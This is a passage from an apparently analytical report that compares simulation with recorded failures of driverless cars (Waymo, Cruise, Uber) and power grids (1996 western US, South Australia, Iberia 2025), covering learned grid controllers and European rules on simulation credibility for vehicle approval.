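In its letter, the Austin school district (Austin ISD) counted 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that the fix was in place. Waymo was still updating cars until 17 November, so some of those five may have involved cars with the old software, but the delay cannot explain the violations in January and March.

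### How Waymo tested the fix

Waymo's recall report describes the testing of the fix only as "successful validation". It does not mention how many bus encounters Waymo used, whether they were simulated or real, or what counted as a success. NHTSA asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) to describe every test and simulation related to the behaviour, along with the criteria and findings. NHTSA asked Waymo the same question in its investigation of the Santa Monica collision, and the space for the answer is blank in the published copy of Waymo's reply.

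In one publicly known physical exercise, held in early December after the fix, Austin's school district lent Waymo its car park and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars and spent four hours there. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, said there were "another two or three violations" after the session. Hafezizadeh described the session as a test of the software, but Waymo said it was collecting data on light patterns and conditions.

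Even as a test, four hours in a car park could show little about a failure that happens once or twice a week across a city. The school district in Austin reported that Waymo's cars illegally passed an average of 1.5 stopped school buses a week. If the cars met 1,000 stopped buses a week, a car with that failure rate would have an 86% chance of completing 100 test approaches without a mistake. By the rule of three, showing that the rate had fallen would take about 2,000 approaches without a failure. A simulator could run that many overnight, but they would be good evidence only if it reproduced whatever had caused the violations.

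The school bus failures may have had more than one cause. Waymo's recall report describes cars that stopped, or began to, and then drove on. Koopman says in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that this does not match the videos, in which many of the cars never visibly stopped or even slowed. Hafezizadeh also said that some did not stop before reaching the bus. If they are right, engineers who tested the fix only on the cases described in the recall report could have seen it pass every test and still left another defect in the software.

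A wrong answer from remote staff also contributed to a violation on 12 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal investigators, describes an empty Waymo car that was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin. The car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

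A simulation that covered only the driving software might have counted the car's initial stop as a success. A simulated assistant who always answered correctly would also have hidden the problem. Suppose the software always stops but asks for help at one bus in ten, and human assistants wrongly answer "No" 1% of the time. The cars would then illegally pass one bus in 1,000. To estimate the real rate, testers need to know how often cars ask for help and how often assistants answer wrongly under time pressure.

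Waymo's "successful validation" in November was not good evidence that the cars would stop for school buses and stay stopped, because violations continued for at least four months. Koopman argues that the repeated failures mean nobody can trust Waymo's validation process to keep problems off the road, including ones it has tried to fix. That goes further than the evidence, since the January violation came from a person's wrong answer and the causes of the others are unknown.

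### The 2026 query and Waymo's reply

When Waymo announced the recall, it said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient and declined to suspend service near schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). NHTSA has since found that most of the incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025. Its query will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Opening a query is not a finding that the fix failed. NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential.

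Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes a statement in which Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". This is compatible with NHTSA's finding, because most of the later incidents could have happened between November and March.

The claim also indicates that the cars have probably improved, unless the district changed how it issues citations or Waymo kept its cars away from the buses. Austin counted five more violations between 20 November and mid-January, or about one per school week. April to early November contains roughly 20 school weeks. If nothing had changed and half of the violations led to citations, Waymo would have received about 10 citations, and the chance of receiving none would be about 1 in 20,000. But any improvement came after months in which real children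 were exposed to a risk that testing before release should have prevented.

Comparisons with human drivers don't settle how serious the problem was. Koopman calculates a rate of 12% for Waymo in Austin, from 24 violations and 200 cars, and estimates that about 1% of the city's human drivers have been caught. This exaggerates the difference, because a taxi on the road for most of the day encounters many more school buses than a private car driven for an hour. A fair comparison would use violations per bus encountered, and NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had met a stopped school bus.

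### Flooded roads and closed lanes

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles and every version of the software since March 2022. Hawkins (2026), in *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles*, counts three publicly reported flood incidents.

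To reveal this defect, a simulator would have had to model the depth of the water and its effect on a moving car. Realistic images of water alone would not have been enough, because the car had recognised the danger. Without a model of the water's effects, a simulated car that slowed down and drove through would have reached the other side and passed the test. The recall report does not mention simulation or any other tests, so it does not show whether Waymo had simulated floods.

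Waymo responded the same day with weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. This narrows the operational design domain but does not fix the defect. If the restrictions prevent nine out of ten encounters with such floods, the failures also fall by about nine-tenths. Waymo can justify the change without an accurate simulation of a flood, but it does need to predict where floods will happen. In its summary of the recall, NHTSA described the final remedy as still under development.

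Waymo restricted freeway driving as an interim measure after its cars drove into closed construction zones on freeways. According to NHTSA, the software could let a car enter such a zone and continue at speed. Hawkins reports at least 13 incidents within five weeks, including five on 19 April. Waymo plans a software update to detect and avoid construction zones.

That cluster suggests the failures were not independent, which matters for any estimate of a failure rate. If 13 independent failures were spread at random over 35 days, the chance of five or more falling on the same day would be about 1 in 1,400. More likely, several cars met the same closure and made the same mistake. The cars run the same software, so a new road layout that causes one to fail will probably cause the next to fail too. The rule of three treats each trip as an independent trial, but one unfamiliar closure can cause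 many failures in an afternoon, and a thousand trips past a junction the cars handle correctly may add little evidence beyond the first few.

### The San Francisco power cut

In December 2025 a major power failure in San Francisco switched off traffic lights, and Waymo's cars stopped and blocked other traffic, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Waymo said later that its software treats a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dead lights that day, but so many sent requests at about the same time that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

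Suppose that the staff can answer 10 requests a minute and the cars normally send 5, so every car gets a prompt reply. If the cars send 15 a minute during a power cut, the backlog grows by 5 a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait half an hour. The stopped cars also cause traffic jams, which may lead other cars to ask for help.

A developer could simulate one car at one dead light a million times without seeing this failure. It appears only in a simulation of the whole fleet that includes a realistic number of staff, the time they take to answer, and the traffic behind each stopped car. The result also depends on fleet size, so a system that worked with 100 cars may fail with 1,000 running the same software. The stall does not show whether Waymo had simulated a citywide power cut, or what such a simulation predicted. Waymo said it would give its cars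 information about power cuts so that they could cross dead lights more decisively.

Nobody reported serious injuries from the stall itself, but a fleet that blocks streets in an emergency can delay ambulances and fire engines. Crash rates per mile do not measure this harm, because a stationary car adds no miles and usually does not cause a crash.

### Cruise's tests with children

In November 2023 the news site The Intercept reported, citing internal documents, that Cruise, a driverless-taxi company owned mainly by General Motors, had seen a safety problem in its own tests and kept its cars on the road. One safety assessment concluded from simulations that Cruise could not rule out that a car without a supervisor would have hit a child. In a physical test, a car detected a toddler-sized dummy but still struck it with its mirror at 28 mph. Cruise replied that it gave children the highest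 safety priority and that no vehicle has zero risk of collision.

Cruise's reply is partly right, because every company that releases a controller accepts some known risk. But Cruise's cars had encountered few small children, so the company had little data for estimating how large this risk was.

A collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 led California to suspend Cruise's driverless permits. A car driven by a human hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but also hit her. The Cruise software misclassified the impact as a side collision and began pulling the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise then recalled 950 vehicles to change how the software responds after a crash.

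Many simulated tests could not reveal such a failure. In the crosswalk search by Koren and colleagues, for example, a run ends when the car hits a pedestrian, because the goal is to find a collision. To find out whether a car makes an injury worse, testers have to continue the simulation after the impact and model a person under or beside the car. That requires physics and sensor data that few simulator developers have had reason to include. The Cruise collision does not prove that the company's own simulations ended too early, and the reports about children do not show that the company knew about this defect.

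### Uber's fatal crash in 2018

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving test car. The safety driver in the car had been looking at a phone. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists the limitations of the software and Uber's oversight of its safety drivers among the safety issues.

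Uber's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then travelling at about 44 mph and was some 110 metres away, roughly four times the distance it needed to stop under hard braking. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded her earlier positions when predicting her path. Its design did not account for pedestrians away from a crossing.

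This is a clear case of a missing situation and a wrong prediction of someone's behaviour. But the gap in the software's design does not establish what Uber's simulations contained. If the same engineers had written the test scenarios and again assumed that pedestrians use crossings, the software could have passed every test. It is also possible that someone saw the problem in a simulation and did not act on it.

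Uber later ran revised software in a simulation of the crash, and the simulated car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This is good evidence that the new version would have handled that encounter better, but much weaker evidence about how it would handle a person who walks faster, carries something else or steps out from behind a van. Engineers repairing a defect usually know exactly which event they want to prevent, so they need to test many variations of it as well as the event itself.

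### How far these cases can be sorted

| Case | What simulation had shown beforehand | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, August 2025 release | Record does not say | New predictions of others' behaviour interacted with older features |
| School buses, November 2025 fix | Record does not say; the fix passed validation of an unstated kind | Probably several causes, with a fix for only one of them |
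| Flooded roads | Record does not say | The car detected the hazard but responded wrongly |
| San Francisco power cut | Not established | Many cars needed the same staff at once |
| Cruise and children | Reportedly showed the problem, and the company went ahead | Too few encounters to estimate the risk |
| Uber, 2018 | Not established | The design did not expect pedestrians away from crossings |

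None of these cases is a confirmed example of false confidence in a simulator. The November school-bus fix comes closest, but it would count only if its validation included simulated bus encounters that the software passed before failing on the road. Companies could show whether a case qualifies by publishing their pre-release test scenarios and results with each recall. NHTSA already asks for this information in its investigations.

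The cases also can't show how often simulation finds dangerous defects before release. Suppose one developer's software has 100 such defects and simulation finds 95 of them, while another's has five and simulation finds none. If all the remaining defects eventually cause recalls, the public sees five defects from each company. Recall reports don't include the 95 defects that the first developer repaired, and nobody can count the collisions those repairs prevented.

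The known failures on the road are an incomplete sample. Austin installed cameras on all 519 of its school buses in 2024, so Waymo's violations there are on video. A Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus without a camera in another city would have left no public evidence unless a bystander filmed it or the company reported it.

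## Power grids: simulated stability and recorded disturbances

Car companies seldom publish what their simulators predicted before a failure. On power grids, outsiders can sometimes compare simulations with what happened, because instruments across the network record each disturbance and engineers can run the same events through their planning models. In the blackouts and disturbances described here, conventional automatic controls ran the equipment and people in control rooms made the decisions. None involved an AI controller, but the cases matter for AI because researchers train and test learned grid controllers on similar models.

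### What a grid controller does

A grid controller has to keep frequency, current and voltage within limits. Frequency, which is 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America, falls when consumers draw more power than generators supply. Current heats the lines, and an overloaded line sags and may touch a tree. Voltage depends largely on reactive power, measured in megavars (Mvar), which moves back and forth between the electric and magnetic fields of equipment without doing useful work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and supplying it raises the voltage.

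Protective relays disconnect equipment within fractions of a second, and automatic controls at power plants respond within seconds. Operators work over minutes, switching lines, changing exports and asking plants to start up. Most research on AI controllers concerns this slower work.

Operators plan around the N-1 rule, which says the grid must survive the loss of any one element, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. According to EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), control rooms typically have software that checks this automatically, for example every 5 or 10 minutes. A grid with 1,000 elements has 1,000 single losses to check, but 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three.

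### Three kinds of grid simulation

A steady power flow is the simplest. For a line without losses, the power it carries is

P = (V₁V₂ / X) sin δ

where V₁ and V₂ are the voltages at its ends, X is its reactance (its opposition to alternating current) and δ is the difference in phase between the ends. The computer solves equations like this for the whole network at once and finds a state in which supply and demand balance. It does not show whether the grid would reach that state after a shock or break up on the way.

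A dynamic stability simulation follows generators, motors and their controls through time, usually in steps of a few milliseconds. One of its main results is the damping ratio ζ of oscillations in which distant groups of generators swing against each other. Each cycle multiplies the size of the swings by about e^(−2πζ). With 5% damping, the swings shrink by 27% per cycle. With no damping they stay the same size, and with −5% they grow by 37% per cycle.

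An electromagnetic model calculates the shape of the voltage wave in steps of microseconds. Engineers need this detail to predict the behaviour of inverters, the electronics that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid. These models take so much computation that engineers usually use them for only part of a network.

### The line-switching contests

Operators can relieve an overloaded line by changing how lines connect inside a substation. A substation with two busbars (the conductors everything connects to) and eight connections allows 2⁷ = 128 arrangements, and ten such substations allow about 10²¹. Nobody can look through that many, so researchers have tried reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error in a simulator.

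The French grid operator RTE and its partners promoted this work through a series of contests called Learning to Run a Power Network, according to the review *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026). The contestants' controllers run in Grid2Op, an open-source simulator that calculates a steady power flow, usually once every five simulated minutes. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) defines the simulator's central measure, ρ, as a line's loading relative to its thermal limit. If a line stays overloaded for too long, the simulator disconnects it, and its power shifts to other lines, which may then overload too. The controller cannot reconnect the disconnected line for the next ten steps, according to the survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

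The contests also include an adversary. *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (2020) proposed it because simulating each possible single-line outage over a long period during operation would take too much computation. The adversary receives the same information as the controller, and at each step it either disconnects a line or does nothing. A controller trained against it should learn to cope with lost lines without simulating each loss in advance.

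For the 2021 contest, the organisers made the adversary more likely to attack heavily loaded lines, as they explain in *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021). If three lines ran at 90%, 60% and 30% of their limits, the adversary would choose them with probabilities of 50%, 33% and 17%. It could attack only one line at a time, because the organisers thought a more aggressive adversary would make the contest unrealistic.

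*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021) describes a hard scenario from an earlier contest. At six in the morning the adversary cut a very-high-voltage line that supplied much of one region, and the power shifted to smaller lines with little capacity to spare. Only one controller got through that day, and it failed later in the same scenario. The organisers saw this as a sign that AI could show operators new ways to use the network, though as an assistant rather than a controller fully in charge.

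The share of scenarios a controller survives does not measure how often it would cause a blackout on a real grid. If the adversary cuts an important line every day and a real grid loses one every month, the contest contains about 30 times as many such emergencies as real operation. Importance-sampling weights could correct for that difference, but not for two lines failing together, because the adversary never produces that situation.

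Researchers have since tried several other designs. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) adapts AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides the work among several learned agents, and *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) builds physical knowledge into the learning. The 2026 review describes the learned methods it covers as solutions to steady-state problems. Tests on steady states alone can show that a controller relieves overloads, but not whether its switching would start an oscillation or trip a power plant's relays.

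### A test on New England's grid model

*Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested a learned voltage controller on a more realistic network. The network model came from ISO New England, which operates the grid in six US states and employs some of the researchers. They merged its roughly 21,000 buses (connection points) into about 1,200. The controller earned a reward when every voltage was between 95% and 105% of its nominal value and a penalty otherwise.

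Shi and colleagues trained a controller on 20 selected outages of one or two grid elements, then tested it on 10 new outages in 5,000 scenarios with varying demand and generation. It corrected every voltage violation in a single step. If the scenarios were independent, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 0.06% with 95% confidence. But the scenarios all used the same 10 outages. Even if the researchers had chosen those at random, ten successes would be consistent, at the same confidence level, with a controller that fails on up to 26% of outages.

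Shi and colleagues also examined the effect of an incorrect model, using two smaller test networks. They trained controllers on models in which the impedance of every line was off by a random amount of up to 20%, then tested them on the correct model. The controllers still kept voltages in range but were less successful at reducing energy losses. Shi and colleagues concluded that this proves the controllers suitable for managing real grids, which overstates the result. The experiment is good evidence that moderate errors in line data do little harm. But the incorrect and correct models came from the same simulator and included the same kinds of equipment, whereas the models that failed in real blackouts left out whole control systems.

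### An adviser in Jiangsu

Grid Mind is the best-known system to be tried in a working control room. Researchers at a Californian laboratory of China's State Grid company developed it with the company's staff in Jiangsu, a province of more than 80 million people. *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced the method and tested it in simulation. Shi and Wang (2019), in *Grid Mind*, presented it as a way to cope with abrupt changes in demand and fast-moving events such as the North American blackout of 2003. The developers installed a prototype in Jiangsu's control centre in November 2019.

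The AI seems to have had less authority than the project's vocabulary suggests. In *Grid Mind*, Duan calls the system an autonomous, closed-loop agent, but says its purpose is to help operators take effective and timely action. By that description, the AI gave advice and people decided what to do with it. Like supervised miles in a driverless car, a good record as an adviser is limited evidence of how the same software would perform alone. Five years after the Jiangsu installation began, Shi and colleagues wrote that the use of such controllers in operating grids was still at an early stage.

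### 10 August 1996: damped in the model, growing on the grid

The clearest comparison between a grid simulation and a recorded disturbance comes from western North America. On a hot afternoon in 1996, a 500-kilovolt (kV) line in Oregon carrying 1,300 megawatts (MW) sagged too close to a tree and disconnected. Its power shifted to other lines, loading some of them to 115% of their thermal limits. About five minutes later, two of those lines failed, one because of a faulty relay and the other because it sagged into a tree.

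At about the same time, thirteen generators at the McNary dam began to disconnect one after another because their protection equipment malfunctioned. Power and voltage started to oscillate across the region. About 75 seconds after the first generator disconnected, the lines between Oregon and California did too, and the western grid broke into four islands. It lost 30,390 MW of load, and 7.49 million customers lost power.

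The standard model that western utilities shared gave false confidence about the whole western grid. In *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*, Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999) ran the recorded sequence of events through that model. The simulated oscillations died away and the grid stayed stable. The simulated voltages did not decline as the real ones had, and the simulated dip in frequency was only 60% as deep as the real one.

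Kosterev and colleagues then made five corrections:

- **The direct-current link to Los Angeles.** The standard model had two terminals, simplified controls and constant power. The real link had four terminals, and as voltages fell, its converters reached their limits and its power began to swing, which made the oscillations worse.
- **Automatic generation control.** After McNary failed, this system raised output at other dams. That put more power on lines that were already under stress. Stability studies did not normally include it.
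- **Steam turbines.** In the model, large steam plants quickly raised their output when frequency fell. Many real ones take minutes to do so.
- **Voltage controls on the lower Columbia River.** Several plants there had limits or operating modes that reduced their support for the voltage.
- **Demand.** The standard model used a simple formula for consumption in the Northwest and Canada. On a hot Saturday much of the real demand came from motors in air conditioners and irrigation pumps.

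With these changes, the simulated oscillations matched the recorded ones much better:

| Stage | Recorded frequency and damping | Corrected simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the oscillations | 0.266 Hz, 0% | 0.247 Hz, 0% |
| After other dams raised their output | 0.242 Hz, −2.66% | 0.237 Hz, −2.62% |
| Just before the break-up | 0.217 Hz, −7.62% | 0.208 Hz, −6.35% |

At −7.62%, the swings grow by about 60% in each 4.6-second cycle. By these figures, the real oscillation grew about 3.5-fold and the simulated one about 2.7-fold over the last 12 seconds that Kosterev and colleagues analysed.

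The match is weaker evidence for the corrected model than it looks. After the first four corrections the simulation still had too much damping, so Kosterev and colleagues changed the demand model to improve the fit. Adding motors was realistic, but a model adjusted to reproduce one disturbance still needs to be tested on another. Kosterev and colleagues also supplied the failures as inputs, so even the corrected model could only show what would follow if thirteen generators tripped at McNary, not that the generators' protection equipment would malfunction.

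### Wind and solar plants that cut their own output

On 28 September 2016, storms brought down transmission lines in South Australia and caused six voltage dips in about two minutes. Nine wind farms then cut their output by 456 MW, a quarter of the state's demand, in less than seven seconds. The link to the neighbouring state of Victoria took up the difference, became overloaded and disconnected, and about 850,000 customers lost power.

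The Australian Energy Market Operator traced the cut to a setting in the turbines' control software. Each turbine could ride through a voltage dip, but it reduced its output or disconnected after a certain number of dips within two minutes. The operator had not known about this setting, and the models it had received from the wind farms did not include it. An engineer who simulated one fault at a time, as the N-1 rule suggests, would have seen the wind farms recover in every run. Even with the setting in the model, a simulation would have revealed the danger only if its scenario contained several faults in quick succession.

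In California that August, a wildfire caused a short circuit on a major line, and solar plants cut their output by nearly 1,200 MW. NERC, which writes North America's reliability standards, found that about 700 MW of the loss came from inverters that misread the distorted voltage wave as a frequency below 57 Hz and disconnected, although the grid's actual frequency stayed close to 60 Hz. Most of the rest came from inverters designed to stop briefly when the voltage was low. An ordinary stability simulation cannot reproduce the misreading because it does not calculate the shape of the wave. Even an electromagnetic model would reproduce it only if it included the inverter's own method of measuring frequency.

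Similar events followed near Odessa, Texas. In May 2021, a fault led solar plants to cut their output by about 1,100 MW. In June 2022, another fault led to the loss of about 1,700 MW of solar power and 840 MW from conventional plants, which together came close to the largest sudden loss that Texas grid operators plan for. Neither event caused a blackout. NERC again found that many plants' models did not represent the protection and controls that caused the losses.

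These losses show that a fault counted as one failure under the N-1 rule can disable dozens of plants. The plants have similar equipment and settings, so they fail in the same way at the same moment, as Waymo's cars seem to have done at closed freeway lanes.

### 28 April 2025: Spain and Portugal

The Iberian blackout began with excessive voltage, which had never before caused a blackout on the European grid. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, led by engineers from two operators unaffected by the blackout. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) found no single cause.

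Two oscillations came first, at 12:03 and 12:19. To stop them, operators reduced exports and connected more lines, including 11 in Spain. According to *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026), damping rose from near zero to about 6% in the first oscillation and to about 4% in the second. Both measures also raised the voltage, because lightly loaded high-voltage lines supply reactive power. Operators had also disconnected shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, because the oscillations had temporarily lowered the voltage.

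EPRI judges the response more harshly, taking the near-zero damping during the oscillations as a sign that the operators' plan was relatively ineffective. The disagreement may be mostly about timing, since damping is bound to be near zero while an oscillation persists, and both oscillations did stop. Two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for EPRI's review, and companies that own power plants have an interest in who is blamed.

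The final collapse took less than 90 seconds:

| Time | Event | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce their output | About 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | |
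| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect | |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects | |

The renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to the power they generated, whatever the voltage. In *The Iberian Blackout*, Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate that at a power factor of 0.98, cutting generation by 500 MW removes about 100 Mvar of absorption. The loss of the Granada transformer removed another 165 Mvar. Each loss raised the voltage at other plants, whose relays then disconnected them too.

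Automatic load shedding worked as designed but could not help, because it was meant mainly for power shortages. Cutting off consumers when the voltage is already too high can raise it further. About 58% of Spain's shunt-reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, and people had to switch in the rest by hand, which they could not do before the grid collapsed.

### Which assumptions were wrong in Spain

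Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, calculated for each day how many conventional plants it needed to control the voltage. Its *The SO presents its report* (2025) says these calculations always assumed that every plant followed the rules, and that some plants did not absorb the required reactive power. The panel's findings partly support this. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that several large generators reached the required reactive output less than 75% of the time. But the panel also noted that the rules did not specify how quickly plants had to respond, and that plants faced no financial penalty for falling short. EPRI adds that fewer voltage-controlling units were scheduled on the day of the blackout than on any other day of 2025.

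The plants' protection systems also differed from what had been assumed. Some relays were set to disconnect at voltages that the rules required plants to withstand, and some acted without the delay that would have let a brief peak pass. Just before the Granada transformer disconnected, the 400 kV grid there was at 417.9 kV, below both the usual European limit of 420 kV and Spain's limit of 435 kV. However, the relay responded to the voltage on the other side of the transformer. Albustami and Taha point out that the standard real-time N-1 check does not include the relay thresholds inside plants, so a grid state can pass the check even when it is about to set off a cascade.

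Red Eléctrica, the grid operator, could not observe solar plants below 1 MW. In *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), it estimates from an unexplained rise in demand that these plants had lost nearly 700 MW of output by about 12:22.

Red Eléctrica maintains that nothing at noon could have even remotely predicted what followed, and that the events went far beyond what the N-1 rule covers. But in its own account, the company describes as a possible prelude the disconnection of two railway transformers near Zaragoza shortly after 11:00, during a rise in voltage while the main grid was within its limits. The record does not show whether a dynamic simulation that morning would have found the grid secure. EPRI notes that no report has documented which analysis tools the control room had or how they performed.

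The panel's simulations, run afterwards, indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, while more inertia (the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators) would not have kept Spain's grid synchronized with the rest of Europe's. Nobody can check these counterfactual simulations directly, but the panel had months of recordings from the event, which no operator has beforehand.

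Albustami and Taha propose a faster check that predicts the voltage at each plant's relay after a possible event. In tests on four standard networks and a 2,000-bus network, it flagged every event that caused a second plant to disconnect within the time it takes a relay to act. Detailed simulations supplied the correct answers, and they built the largest case to reproduce the Iberian mechanism, so the results do not show how the check would perform on a real grid with unknown settings. When the data on a relay are too poor to reach a conclusion about a plant, the check reports this instead of counting the plant as safe, and other grid simulations could usefully do the same.

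### How the same day would look to a learned controller

A controller trained on line loading could have rated the Iberian grid as safer while the danger was growing. When operators cut exports to France by 1,300 MW, many lines carried less power, so ρ would have fallen on those lines while the voltage rose. The 2025 survey reports that most contest entries since 2020 have also included a built-in rule to reconnect lines as soon as possible, because a grid is usually more robust with more lines in service. In Spain, connecting lines helped with the oscillations but made the overvoltage worse.

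A reward based on voltage might not have helped. Shi and colleagues used a band that runs from 380 to 420 kV on a 400 kV grid, so the controller would have earned a reward at 417.9 kV, the voltage moments before the Granada transformer disconnected. The last link to France was lost 27 seconds after the disconnection, less than a tenth of a single five-minute step in Grid2Op.

The panel wants operators to replace manual switching of reactors with automatic control, and software could have acted in time when people could not. But a controller trained in simulation can learn to avoid tripping a plant's relay only if the simulator includes that relay.

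### Checking models against recorded events

*Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015) reports that after the 1996 blackout, the western utilities' coordinating council required power plants to undergo performance tests, with updates every five years, and used the results in its models. Utilities also installed instruments that measure voltage and current many times a second and precisely timestamp each reading, so engineers can compare a whole disturbance with its simulation. NASPI, a North American group that promotes these instruments, stresses in its guidance that even a model that was once accurate has to be rechecked, because plants and grids change.

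NERC later made such checks mandatory across North America. Under its standard MOD-033, regional planners must compare their steady-state power-flow model with actual conditions at least once every 24 months, and their dynamic model with a recorded local disturbance on a similar schedule. If no suitable disturbance occurs in that time, they use the next one. Each planner writes its own guidelines for how large a difference is unacceptable. Two other standards, MOD-026 and MOD-027, took effect in 2014 and required owners of large generators to verify their models of the generators' voltage and power controls against a staged test or a recorded event about every ten years.

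Those rules suited large conventional plants better than inverters, whose behaviour can change with a software update. In October 2023 the US energy regulator, FERC, issued Order 901, which required NERC to write new standards for solar, wind and battery plants. The standards must cover data sharing, performance during disturbances and the validation of models against real behaviour, and all of them must be in force by 2030.

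Required comparisons of grid models with recorded disturbances are stronger evidence than anything driverless-car companies publish about their simulators, because the disturbances are real and the planners did not stage them. Their weakness is that most recorded disturbances are mild. On 10 August 1996, the link to Los Angeles at first held its power constant, as the standard model predicted. It departed from the prediction only when the voltage had fallen so far that the converters reached their limits. A planner who had checked the model against an ordinary line fault the week before would probably have found that it matched the link's behavior.

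## What regulators and standards ask of simulation evidence

Like the North American grid standards, European rules for driverless vehicles require companies to compare simulation with reality but let them decide how large a difference is acceptable. Vehicle and robot rules mostly treat simulation as a way to show that a controller passes particular tests. They give little guidance on when a simulated failure rate can be used in place of a real one, although aviation authorities have accepted simulated rates for a few narrow tasks for decades.

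### The credibility assessment

The *New Assessment/Test Method for Automated Driving (NATM) Guidelines* (2022, listed on GlobalAutoRegs) set out a testing method that combines simulation, track tests, road tests, an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring of vehicles in service. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body where governments agree common vehicle rules, received the guidelines that year. They are not binding, but the European Commission included a credibility assessment very similar to theirs in Regulation 2022/1426, which sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles.

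A manufacturer that uses simulation has to give the approval authority a "simulation handbook". Its main contents are:

- **Stated use.** The manufacturer describes what each test is for, which scenarios and parameter ranges the simulator covers, and its known limitations.
- **Version records.** The manufacturer stores every version of the simulator that produced approval data and can trace each result to its version.
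- **Comparison with physical tests.** The manufacturer chooses measures such as position, speed or the moment braking starts, sets a limit for the difference between simulation and reality, and justifies that limit.
- **Uncertainty.** The manufacturer estimates the uncertainty in the inputs, the parameters and the structure of the model, works out its effect on the results, and adds safety margins where necessary.

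The regulation does not specify how large the margins should be. Suppose a simulated car stops 1.5 metres short of a pedestrian, and the error in its stopping distance has a standard deviation of half a metre. If the required margin is two standard deviations, or 1 metre, the car passes. But if the error follows a normal distribution, the real car would still hit the pedestrian about once in 740 such encounters. Reducing that to one in a million would require a margin of about 2.4 metres.

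Manufacturers can also choose whether to validate the whole simulator against reality or only parts of it, such as the sensor models or the vehicle's movement. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that reducing one discrepancy does not by itself show that simulated and physical tests would lead to the same verdict. The authority may run physical tests of the complete simulator, but does not have to.

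The rules on extrapolation are in tension. The assessment should define an "envelope" within which the manufacturer may use the simulator, but the validation scenarios must also be sufficient for the simulator to "perform in the same manner in scenarios outside of the validation scope". If braking in the simulator matches track tests at 30 and 60 km/h on a wet road, it is reasonable to trust the simulator at 45 km/h on that road, but no number of wet-road tests would justify trusting it on ice.

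### European approval: pass marks and a death rate

Simulation cannot replace the prescribed physical tests, but manufacturers may use it to support the rest of their safety argument, especially for scenarios that are hard to stage on a track or road.

Many of the requirements are pass/fail rules. When another vehicle cuts in, for instance, the automated vehicle must avoid a collision if the time to collision is at least

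v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

where v is the closing speed, β the braking deceleration (6 metres per second squared if everyone is seated and belted), ρ the 0.1 seconds before braking starts and τ the 0.3 seconds it takes to reach full force. At a closing speed of 60 km/h this comes to 1.64 seconds, or a gap of about 27 metres. A car that crashes when it has only 1.5 seconds can still comply. Simulation suits this kind of rule well, because testers can run thousands of cut-ins on either side of the limit and check a few on a track.

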